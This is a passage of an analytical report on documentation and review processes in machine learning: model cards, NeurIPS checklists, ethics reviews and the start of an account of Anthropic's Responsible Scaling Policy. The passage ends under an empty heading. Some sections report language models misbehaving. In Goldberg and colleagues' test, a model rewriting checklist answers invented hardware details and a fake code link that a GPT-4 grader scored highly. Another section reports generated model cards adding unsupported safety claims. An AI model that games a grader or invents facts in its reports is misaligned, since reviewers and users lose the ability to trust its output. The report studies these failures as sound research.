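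Some reluctance comes from misjudging a method's benefit. Klein used to be an "STPA hater" but came to support STPA after working with it, much as Fagan's skeptical programmers came to support inspections after a few of them. Their earlier doubts, though mistaken, may have been reasonable given the evidence they had.

A company could test these explanations by randomly giving some teams protected time and credit for hazard analysis, others a persuasive talk, and others one trial of the method on a real project, while leaving the rest alone. If only the first group kept using the method, incentives would be the likely problem. If the talk worked, attitude would be a better explanation, and if one trial was enough, people had probably underestimated the benefit. The company would have to count the real hazards each team found, because teams given credit for completing forms would mostly fill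 them in without looking hard for hazards.

It is also possible that B is smaller than c, in which case the people who refuse are right. None of these studies measured B. A company could start to measure it by giving analysts the original designs of systems that later failed, without telling them what went wrong, and counting how many of the failures they anticipate. It would also need to count false alarms, because an analyst could anticipate every failure by listing every conceivable problem.

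## Model cards and dataset documentation

A hazard analysis can take weeks, so researchers have also offered machine learning teams a much shorter form of documentation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a model should publish a one- or two-page "model card" describing its uses, data, performance and limits. Frontier companies later expanded the format into much longer system cards. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, now labels every model's description page a model card. Nobody has to approve these pages, so they are good evidence of what people do with a lightweight process when their work isn't checked.

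### What a model card contains

The proposal has nine sections:

1. Model details: who made the model, when, which version it is and how it works.
2. Intended use: what the model is for, who should use it and which uses are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and conditions that might affect performance.
4. Metrics: how the developers measured performance and why they chose those measures.
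5. Evaluation data: what they tested the model on.
6. Training data: the same information about the data the model learned from, as far as the developers can share it.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor, and for combinations such as age and sex.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

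The quantitative analyses are the most demanding part of a model card, because developers usually published only an overall score. One of Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it classified someone as smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups. Another compares two versions of a model that detects abusive comments. The first did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Users had already noticed the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine model cards could help teams find such faults earlier. Most of that benefit would come from running the tests needed to fill in the card.

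A model card does not include independent review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommend outside audits alongside the card.

Timnit Gebru, one of the model card's inventors, also led Datasheets for Datasets, a proposal that applies the same idea to data. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), datasheets cover a dataset's characteristics and purpose, and how people collected and processed it. For the model that screens job applications, a datasheet would record that the training labels came from past hiring decisions, so a reader could suspect that the model had learned the company's old prejudices.

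### Who does the work and who benefits

A card takes little time to write if the author already has the information. For an experiment in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for other people's models in about 40 minutes each. If 500 people download a model and a good card saves each of them ten minutes of investigation, they save about 83 hours in total, but the author saves none. The people who might benefit most, such as job applicants whom the model would wrongly reject, may never know the card exists. The same mismatch between who does the work and who benefits discourages hazard analysis.

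Not every model needs a card. In October 2022, about 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had one, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. At 40 minutes each, writing cards for the rest would have taken one person over 15 years, mostly for models that few people used. Uploading a model takes little effort, so many uploads are closer to experiments than to finished products. An author could wait to write a card until people start relying on the model, but by then the author may have forgotten the details or moved on.

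### What authors fill in

Four studies have measured how complete the cards on Hugging Face are, with very different samples and methods.

In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 60% of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022 had no card. They then read a random sample of 378 cards. Liang and colleagues used software to search for each section in all 32,111 cards available that October. Hugging Face has since grown much larger, so neither study describes its current state.

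In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 39 items for each of the 500 most downloaded models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated whether 100 cards for models of many types and sizes covered each topic in detail, superficially or not at all.

| Study | Date of data | Sample | Share covering performance | Share covering limits or risks |
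|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 378 cards | 6.9% (metrics) | 0.3% (ethical considerations) |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | 15.4% (evaluation) | 17.4% (limitations) |
| Kadasi and colleagues | August 2024 | 500 models | 26% (evaluation) | 4% (bias, risks and limitations) |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 cards | over 90% (metrics) | about 60% (bias and fairness) |

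These figures can't show whether cards have improved, because the samples are too different. In Kadasi and colleagues' study of 500 models, the top 100 received over 99.99% of the downloads, so hardly anyone used the other 400. The 60% that Mamirov and colleagues found for bias includes superficial mentions. Liang and colleagues' figures for the 100 most downloaded models may be the best guide to the cards people actually read, though they date from 2022. Of those models, 47% had an evaluation section and 39% had a limitations section.

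Model cards usually give more attention to performance than to limits and risks, although Liang and colleagues' full sample is a slight exception. Authors were much more consistent in describing how they made the model, and 74.3% of cards in that sample had a training section.

A section heading doesn't guarantee any content. About 52% of the model cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all the cards had the heading with nothing under it, so only about one card in five had any text there. They found the same problem in 321 dataset cards, for which Hugging Face enforced a standard set of main headings. About two thirds described how the data were structured, but only 12% identified the people who had labelled the data, and only 9% of the sections on considerations for using the data had any content.

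Even a completed section may not be much use. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, rated 132 model descriptions from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, but under 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and under 10% gave any measurements. One company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, which is weak reassurance because a model can often infer someone's background from other details, such as their address. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people was much more useful because it listed conditions in which the model might fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and poor light.

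Basic omissions can also make a model hard to use safely. For 23% of the models Kadasi and colleagues examined, outputs had names such as "LABEL_0", with no explanation of which label meant positive and which meant negative. A user who guessed wrong would get every positive and negative result backwards.

Kadasi and colleagues also state that 88% of authors overstated their models' performance, but their evidence doesn't support this. Most authors hadn't identified their test data, so Kadasi's team compared the published scores with scores on other datasets. Models often do worse on unfamiliar data, so an honest author could easily have been counted among the 88%.

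### Why limits and risks stay blank

Authors may describe training and leave out risks because they already have the training information. They had to choose settings to train the model, and they probably calculated an overall score to decide whether it was any good. Finding the model's limits takes additional work. Lack of time and credit also discourages documentation, but it applies to all documentation and so doesn't explain why authors include training and omit risks.

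For example, a test set of 1,000 photographs might include only 50 older men. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of the time, both overall and for this group:

All 1,000 photographs: 100 errors, 95% confidence interval about 8% to 12%

50 older men: 5 errors, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 21%

The overall result is fairly precise, but the model's true error rate for older men could be half or twice the measured rate. Matching the overall precision would take 1,000 photographs of older men, or 20,000 photographs in total if their share stayed the same. Someone would also have to label the age and sex of everyone pictured. Even a short model card may therefore require extensive testing.

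The evaluation sections that Liang and colleagues read tended to give one score for the whole test set. Cards with a single score count as complete in a survey but omit the breakdown of results that model cards were invented to provide.

Authors also have little to gain from disclosing a weakness when nobody reviews the card. They have more reason to add a disclaimer, which requires no testing and might protect them if something goes wrong. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer. Telling users that a model is "not intended for production" is better than nothing, but it doesn't help them predict when the model will fail.

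### Downloads and reminders

Authors might write better cards if doing so made their models more popular. Liang and colleagues tested this in November 2022 by adding detailed cards to 42 fairly popular models that had short cards or none. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 similar models and left them alone. They measured average weekly downloads for three weeks before and after the change, and took the difference between the groups:

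effect = change with new cards − change without new cards

Researchers added model cards in two batches a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in a comparison group left unchanged, so the cards had no apparent effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group didn't change significantly.

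Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each batch. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could account for much of the difference. The experiment gives some reason to hope that authors benefit from writing cards, but establishing this would take a much larger trial. It also didn't measure whether anyone used the models more safely.

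Bhat and colleagues built DocML to remind data scientists to fill in model cards as they work. It is an add-on for the notebooks in which they write and run code. It displays the card's sections beside the code, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the relevant code and flags any that are empty when the user exports the card.

Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part in a test of DocML, eight using it and eight working without it. After learning about model cards, they all spent about 20 minutes improving the documentation of an existing model and another 20 building and documenting a new one. Three people in the DocML group added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race, and nobody in the other group did.

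This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, there is a 10% chance that all three would be in the DocML group. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to the tool only at the end of the second task. Excluding that person, the chance rises to 20%.

DocML didn't help people correct mistakes. The researchers planted three inconsistencies between the starting card and the code. The DocML group fixed 9 of a possible 24, and the other group fixed 10. The tool may have drawn attention to a neglected topic, but there is no sign that it made the rest of the card more accurate.

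### What a program can fill in

Some of a model card requires no thought because software can copy it exactly from the training program. The program already has the hyperparameters (the settings that control how the model learns), and it can record the versions of the data and code, the hardware, the running time and the test scores.

Automation can greatly increase the share of model cards that include a given section. Of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues studied, only 639 (2%) had a section on environmental impact, and in 542 of those the text came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. Without those tools' text, the share would have been 0.3%.

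However, automation has to be part of a tool that people already use. Google released a Model Card Toolkit in 2020 that could add statistics and test results to a card, but when Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found only one project with a card made using it. The toolkit's users had to add it to their code and still write the harder sections themselves, whereas AutoTrain gave its users the text automatically.

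Those sections require decisions that don't appear in any training log. The log might contain the hiring model's learning rate and accuracy, but not whether the company should let the model reject people without a recruiter reading their applications. Someone has to think about who could be harmed and decide which uses to advise against. Automatic logging could give authors more time for this, but it could also make an unfinished card look complete.

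### Cards written by language models

Language models can write every section of a model card, including those that authors avoid. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) found that early models answered model card questions poorly. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) reported that generated cards were longer and more informative than human-written ones, although they could still contain invented statements.

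Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, measured errors in two kinds of task, using 48 popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words. In the easier task, a language model had to rearrange each card under standard headings without adding anything. The researchers checked the results by hand and found invented or misinterpreted content in about 10% of the sections.

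The errors were concentrated in the sections that required judgment. The language model added unsupported content about the intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, often by listing audiences the author hadn't mentioned, such as researchers, businesses and educators. The ethical considerations section also had errors in 15 cards, compared with two for training details. In ten cards, the language model copied the template's description of the ethics section as if it were the answer.

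In the harder task, a language model wrote new cards from each model's files and research paper. A jury of AI models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 averaged 1.4 incorrect sections each, so about 2% of all sections contained an error. These rates are uncertain because nobody checked the jury's verdicts by hand, and one of the main jurors had also written the cards.

About 60% of the errors the jury found involved misreporting a source, such as giving the wrong dataset size or hyperparameter. Sometimes the sources disagreed. For one speech recognition model, the generated card gave the number of audio channels as 80, following the research paper, while the model's settings file specified 128. A program that copied the number from the settings file would have avoided this error, so it makes little sense to have a language model rewrite facts that software can copy directly.

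An error rate also doesn't count missing information. Toma and colleagues told the language model to write "Insufficient information" when it couldn't find an answer. It left the training dataset blank in 17 cards and caveats blank in 12, while each was blank in 3 of the originals. The original authors evidently knew things that weren't in the files. Most models also have less documentation than these 48, and many have no research paper, which was the most useful source.

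In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found omissions on a larger scale. They had ten language models write cards from research papers and compared these with 2,541 reference cards, which also drew on code and Hugging Face pages. The best model omitted 21% of the fields in model cards and 30% in dataset cards. On average, the models filled in over 70% of fields such as model details and performance, but under 50% of those on ethics and maintenance. AI also did most of the work on the reference cards, and the best-scoring model had helped select the evidence for them, so its score may be inflated.

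Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones probably copy numbers more accurately and overlook less. A capable model might also think of misuses that a rushed author would miss, or run the tests on particular groups itself. Generated cards could then be much better than most human-written ones. But the developers still have to decide which uses they will support and whether a risk is serious enough to change the model. If they publish the text without reading it, the card may describe a hazard that nobody on the team has considered.

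Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, prefers tools that help people write documentation over tools that write it for them, but argues that even low-quality automatic documentation is better than none. That is reasonable for a model's architecture or training settings, which users can often check against the files, but harder to defend for safety. When Toma and colleagues' system rearranged the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original. If the section had been blank, users would at least have known to do their own tests.

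## Checklists and impact statements required of researchers

Conferences have more leverage over researchers than Hugging Face, which publishes a model whether or not its model card mentions any risks. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the leading ones reject most submissions, so authors will fill in whatever forms the organizers require. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, made a checklist compulsory in 2019, required a written statement about social impact in 2020 and replaced that statement with checklist questions in 2021. Researchers complete these forms after they have chosen their data and run most of their experiments, although publication seems a sensible time to ask for assurance because it is a promotion point.

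### Code sharing and the first NeurIPS checklist

An experiment is reproducible if someone else can get the same result from the same data and code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS tried to encourage reproducibility in 2019 with a code-sharing policy, a checklist and a challenge to replicate published papers.

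NeurIPS's code policy said that code was expected, but not required, with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and authors had until the deadline for the final version to provide it. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with a link to code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML, another large conference, also encouraged code that year and reached 67%. These figures don't show whether both policies worked or the whole field was already moving toward sharing code.

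When authors first submitted their papers, about 40% said they had included code. At least one reviewer confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers may have overlooked a link in some of the others, but the gap is large enough to make any figure based on authors' own answers doubtful.

Reviewers didn't always look at the code they had. In a survey after the review period, reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that a paper came with code. They had opened it in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. Another 3,881 responses came from reviewers who had no code and wished they did. Reviewers evidently want code more often than they read it, though having it available may still help readers after publication.

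The checklist had authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their methods and results. About a third of reviewers (34%) found the answers useful for judging a paper. One answer shows how easily authors could complete the form without improving their work. Error bars show how much a result varies, for example between training runs with different random seeds. In 36% of submissions, the authors said error bars didn't apply to them, yet 89% of submissions claimed to describe how the authors ran their experiments. The two groups must overlap:

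36% + 89% − 100% = 25%

In at least a quarter of submissions, therefore, authors reported experiments but treated error bars as irrelevant. Reviewers could see this from the checklist, but the authors had still complied with the rules.

The replication challenge was the only part of the program in which outsiders tested the results. Volunteers from 73 institutions, many of them students doing a course project, signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Because the volunteers chose the papers, their results can't show what share of all NeurIPS papers could be reproduced. Pineau and colleagues also found that most reports were too nuanced to reduce to a score. They reported no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the quality of papers.

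### What 10,405 checklists can show

Conferences in natural language processing (NLP) introduced a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzed 10,405 responses from four conferences. Authors had to say whether their papers included details such as the number of parameters in each model, but they didn't have to include those details.

Conferences accepted a larger share of the papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist. This doesn't mean the checklist improved those papers. Careful researchers probably run better experiments and report them more fully, so they would have had more "yes" answers and more acceptances even if the checklist had no effect.

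The pattern also failed to hold for the 664 submissions that answered "yes" to everything, which had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box to get past the form, which would mean they completed the checklist without engaging with its questions.

Comparing papers from before and after the checklist gets closer to its effect. For an earlier study, Dodge, Smith and others had read 50 papers from a 2018 conference and recorded how many included each of ten items. Authors in 2020 and 2021 reported eight of the ten more often. But people had checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures came from the authors. Suppose the share of papers reporting some item appeared to rise from 60% to 80%, and authors overstated it as much as the NeurIPS figures for code suggest:

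80% × 0.715 ≈ 57%

The apparent improvement would then have been a slight decline. Authors may be more accurate about other items than about code, so Magnusson and colleagues are probably right to call this evidence of a possible increase. Reporting rates barely changed over the following year.

Some authors collected new data but neither shared it nor described how they collected it, which left reviewers with little to judge. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of these papers, compared with 39.4% overall. Even so, most NLP reviewers found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

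A conference could properly measure the effect of a checklist by requiring it from a random half of its authors. People who didn't know which half a paper came from would then record what was missing from it.

### Broader impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. The statement could be any length and didn't count toward the page limit. The consequences of writing a poor one were less clear. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

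For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The average statement was 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. That statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. The requirement allowed interested researchers to do serious work without making others do the same.

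Statements tended to dwell on benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement, though they acknowledge that the measure is crude. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and found some that described only benefits. Other authors wrote that the consequences depended on how people used the work, which is true of almost any method and gives readers little to act on. A few statements were much more specific, including one warning that an algorithm could make the wrong recommendation if a worker entered data incorrectly.

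Both analyses cite Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS. Respondents expressed "nonchalance" about the statement and saw it as a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it and nearly half less than one. Still, some who supported the requirement said that thinking about the consequences was its most valuable part, and 16% had sought outside help. The sample is too small to represent the thousands of people who submit to NeurIPS, but one would expect authors who felt this way to write short, mildly positive statements.

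Authors had good reason to write little, since a bland paragraph met the requirement and a frank account of possible harm might worry a reviewer. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some NeurIPS authors also confused the new statement with the impact statements that research funders require. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' requirements tend to emphasize public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms.

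NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. Its organizers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist with a question about whether the paper discussed potential negative impacts. The question still directed attention to harm, and authors could discuss the subject wherever it fitted best. But the discussion now counted toward the page limit, and although NeurIPS allowed an extra page, authors could fill it with results instead. Ashurst and colleagues also expected it to become harder to monitor what authors wrote, because the discussion could be anywhere in the paper.

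### Ethics objections at the end of a project

Conference reviewers can also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which puts more pressure on an author than a blank text box does. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what authors did after their papers were flagged. They followed 446 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews and rejected papers. Each paper later appeared in a new version.

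The authors changed nothing related to the concern in 217 cases and mainly changed the wording in another 153. Only 76 papers (17%) had relevant changes to the methods or procedures, such as removing people's identifying details or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Those papers' authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concessions out of the next version.

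Some authors may have been right to ignore a flag, since flags can be mistaken and usually only one reviewer had raised the concern. The sample also leaves out projects that people abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect. On the other hand, some of the 76 might have changed their methods anyway. Still, it isn't surprising that few people redo an experiment for reviewers who no longer have any say over the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the main submission, while authors can still change the design, and want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

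### Stanford's review before funding

In 2020, Stanford University tried an early review, the Ethics and Society Review, for grants from a large AI institute at the university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, describe it in *ESR* (2021). The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund but didn't release the money until the researchers had completed the review.

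Applicants wrote a statement, typically about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society. At first many named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organizers added a second part that required applicants to explain how they would reduce each risk and what this meant for the research design. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal. If the reviewers had concerns, the researchers had to respond, in writing or in a meeting, until the panel was satisfied.

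One team planned to build AI tutors that would keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for retention might focus on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team agreed to work with experts on educational equity and to design the system for use with a teacher in the room.

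In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response on all 6 large proposals and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panelists raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned, which is good evidence that the review was substantive.

The evidence that the review changed projects is weaker. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of the responses indicated that the review had influenced the project's design. When interviewers asked people from 15 projects for details, four could name a concrete change, such as reorganizing the research around privacy. Six others were too early in their work to say but expected some influence, and five reported no change. One team said the panel's concerns were about data it had already collected, so even this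 review came too late for some decisions. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and they hadn't yet checked whether teams kept their promises.

Every survey respondent was willing to go through the review again, but among those the panel hadn't asked for a response, 37% would do so only if required. Several wanted more guidance, especially on which risks mattered most. One researcher who went through several rounds said the last one felt like "busy work" because the questions weren't going to change the design.

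An engineer on a Stanford team described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the review panel. Most of the researchers in the NeurIPS survey had spent less time than that on their statements. The Stanford team may have been unusually conscientious, but it also had a panel that would respond, a grant that depended on the response, and the chance to change its plans.

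Each proposal has to wait for separate approvers, so the review isn't lightweight in every respect. The workload is manageable because the panel reviews each grant only once, however many experiments it funds. Professors' time still limits how many proposals the panel can review. Bernstein and colleagues expected that reviewing 100 or 400 proposals would require junior staff to screen out the safer ones, which they thought might halve the panel's work.

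### The surgical safety checklist

People who argue for short processes often point to surgery. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist requires operating teams to pause and confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. A 2009 study reported that deaths and complications fell sharply at eight hospitals after they introduced it. Pineau and colleagues cite the surgical checklist as a success when they argue for checklists in research.

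Ontario later required its hospitals to use a short surgical checklist that had worked very well in one study, but Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths afterwards.

The usual explanation is poor implementation. A hospital that volunteers for a study is likely to train its staff and have someone on site who believes in the project, whereas a mandate can produce completed forms without the conversation they are supposed to prompt. Suppose the checklist prevents 30% of deaths when a team uses it properly, but only one team in five does:

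0.30 × 0.20 = 6% fewer deaths

A study could easily miss a fall that small, so Urbach and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the checklist is useless. The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed. Ontario's hospitals may also have had fewer preventable deaths to begin with.

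Another disadvantage of research checklists is that a researcher typically completes the form alone after finishing the work, whereas a surgical team goes through its checklist aloud before operating, with colleagues present who can object.

### A language model that checks the checklist

By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had grown to 15 questions, each requiring a short justification. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could help authors with it. For each question in turn, their assistant gave GPT-4 the paper, the question and the author's answer. GPT-4 looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and scored the answer. Authors used it voluntarily before submitting, and reviewers never saw the results.

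Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant. Of the 63 who completed the later survey, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or their answers. Of 52 comments about problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. In one case, GPT-4 treated a thought experiment as a real experiment and generated a request for details of the setup.

The complaints about strictness were reasonable. GPT-4 marked at least 8 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and at least 12 in more than half of the submissions. An author with 12 warnings can't easily tell which one matters. Google would have switched off a bug-finding check that produced so many unhelpful comments.

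It is also unclear how much the papers improved. When authors said what they would change, the most common plan, mentioned by 14 people, was to expand the checklist justifications. Only six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing resources. In the 40 papers that went through the assistant twice, over half of the revised justifications more than doubled in length. Longer justifications may help reviewers find information, but they don't make an experiment sounder.

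Goldberg and colleagues then tried to cheat their own system. They left the papers unchanged and had another language model rewrite the justifications using the assistant's feedback. After three attempts, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewritten answers included a description of hardware that wasn't in the paper and a made-up web address for the code, and the assistant gave both full marks. There is no evidence that real authors did this, and they had little reason to, since the scores didn't affect acceptance. They would have a reason if a conference used such scores to make decisions.

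GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would make fewer mistakes and could open the link to check for code. But authors can use the same models to write more convincing justifications. An assistant would be harder to fool if it ignored the justifications and looked for the evidence on its own.

### Checking results without the code

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) argue in *Position* that conferences should focus on evidence reviewers can verify, because conferences are unlikely to force everyone to release code. Companies may have legal or commercial reasons to refuse, and published code can still differ from what the paper describes.

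Hicsonmez and colleagues also think that voluntary sharing has stopped improving. They used a language model to help search for code in papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 the share of papers with training code fell at all five, although the share with either training or testing code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML. At NeurIPS that broader share was about 49%. It can't be compared directly with the 2019 figure of 74.4%, because Hicsonmez and colleagues counted only repositories they could download and in which they found actual code.

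Under their proposal, authors would submit the logs that their software already produces during training and testing, and a reviewer would compare these with the paper. In a second stage, authors would also supply the model's outputs and the short program that calculates the score. A reviewer would run the program to check whether it gives the published score. The conference would publish the outcome beside the paper, and authors who couldn't supply the material would have to explain why.

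Inspecting the logs and recalculating the score would catch some mistakes that a checklist can't. The logs would include the size of the dataset, so a reviewer could notice if it was smaller than the paper reported. Recalculating the score would expose an error in the evaluation program or a number copied incorrectly. Neither check would reliably reveal that a model had trained on its test questions, and a dishonest author could forge the outputs. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

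For authors the extra work is small, because most of them keep logs anyway. Reviewers would have more to do. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a simple evaluation program took about 5 minutes and checking a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. If each check took an hour and the conference accepted one submission in four, the totals would be:

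Checking every submission: 5,290 × 4 ≈ 21,000 hours

Checking accepted papers only: 5,290 hours

Hicsonmez and colleagues want the checks done during review, so that the results can influence which papers are accepted. A conference could instead accept papers provisionally, check only those, and withdraw acceptance if the authors can't explain a mismatch. This would keep most of that influence with a quarter of the work.

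## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Stanford's researchers took the ethics panel seriously partly because they couldn't receive their grants until they had responded to it. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to put itself under similar pressure with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which committed the company to hold back models if it didn't have the safeguards they needed. The RSP was the first frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. Most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from Anthropic and its staff, who saw the process from the inside but had a stake in how it looked.

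### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program would be at ASL-1, and Anthropic's own models at the time were at ASL-2. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes how a model would move up:

1. Thresholds. Anthropic named abilities that would be too dangerous to handle with its existing safeguards. One example, as the company worded it in 2024, was giving meaningful help with a biological weapon to someone with a basic technical background.
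2. Tests. Anthropic tested a model, even partway through training, once it had used four times as much computing power as the last model tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months, because later adjustments could make a model more capable.
3. Safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, it had to act as if the model had it. That meant moving to ASL-3, with tighter security and stronger defenses against misuse.
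4. Pause. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing the model until they were.

On paper, the policy avoids several common complaints about heavyweight processes. Anthropic had to test a few large models instead of every experiment, and it needed the expensive safeguards only once a model might be dangerous. An inconclusive test counted against the model. Anthropic also tried to decide beforehand which results would be unacceptable, so that people under pressure to release a product couldn't relax the standard later. It accepted that some thresholds would be crude as a result.

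The pause had exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, but required Anthropic to press the US government to act.

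Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy in under three years: 1.0 in September 2023, 2.0 in October 2024, 2.1 in March 2025, 2.2 in May 2025, and 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026.

### Late tests and new security rules

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the policy's first year and found a few lapses, which it describes in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It had finished one set of tests three days late. The policy had also relied on placeholder tests without making clear how or where staff should record changes to them. In some tests, the company might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

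The three days hardly matter. Anthropic used them to improve the tests, and a team that cared only about the deadline could have run worse tests on time. Failing to bring out a model's full ability is potentially much more serious. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of single attempts. Someone who makes ten independent attempts, and can recognize a good result, will succeed with probability:

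1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Anthropic said none of this mattered much because its models were still far enough from the thresholds. That is plausible for 2024 models, but the company was judging its own tests. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance.

The security rules affected many more people than the tests did. ASL-3 security was meant to stop thieves without state backing from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic expected this to require "changing every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows", and about 8% of its staff already worked on security or related areas. The company was most worried that an attacker would take over an employee's computer, so it planned to grant only temporary access with as few permissions as possible, and to require more than one person to authorize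 it.

Anthropic reported that staff received this rule well, even though it requires them to ask permission to do ordinary work, which researchers seem likely to hate. Anthropic said this was because its engineering, research, communications and finance teams already reviewed one another's work, and its security team had spent a lot of time with researchers working out how to keep them productive. This fits the survey of developers by Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis, in which compatibility with existing practices helped predict whether people intended to follow a methodology. But Anthropic was still introducing the controls when it wrote this, and it didn't report how long people waited for access or how often they found ways around the rule.

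### What the policy got built

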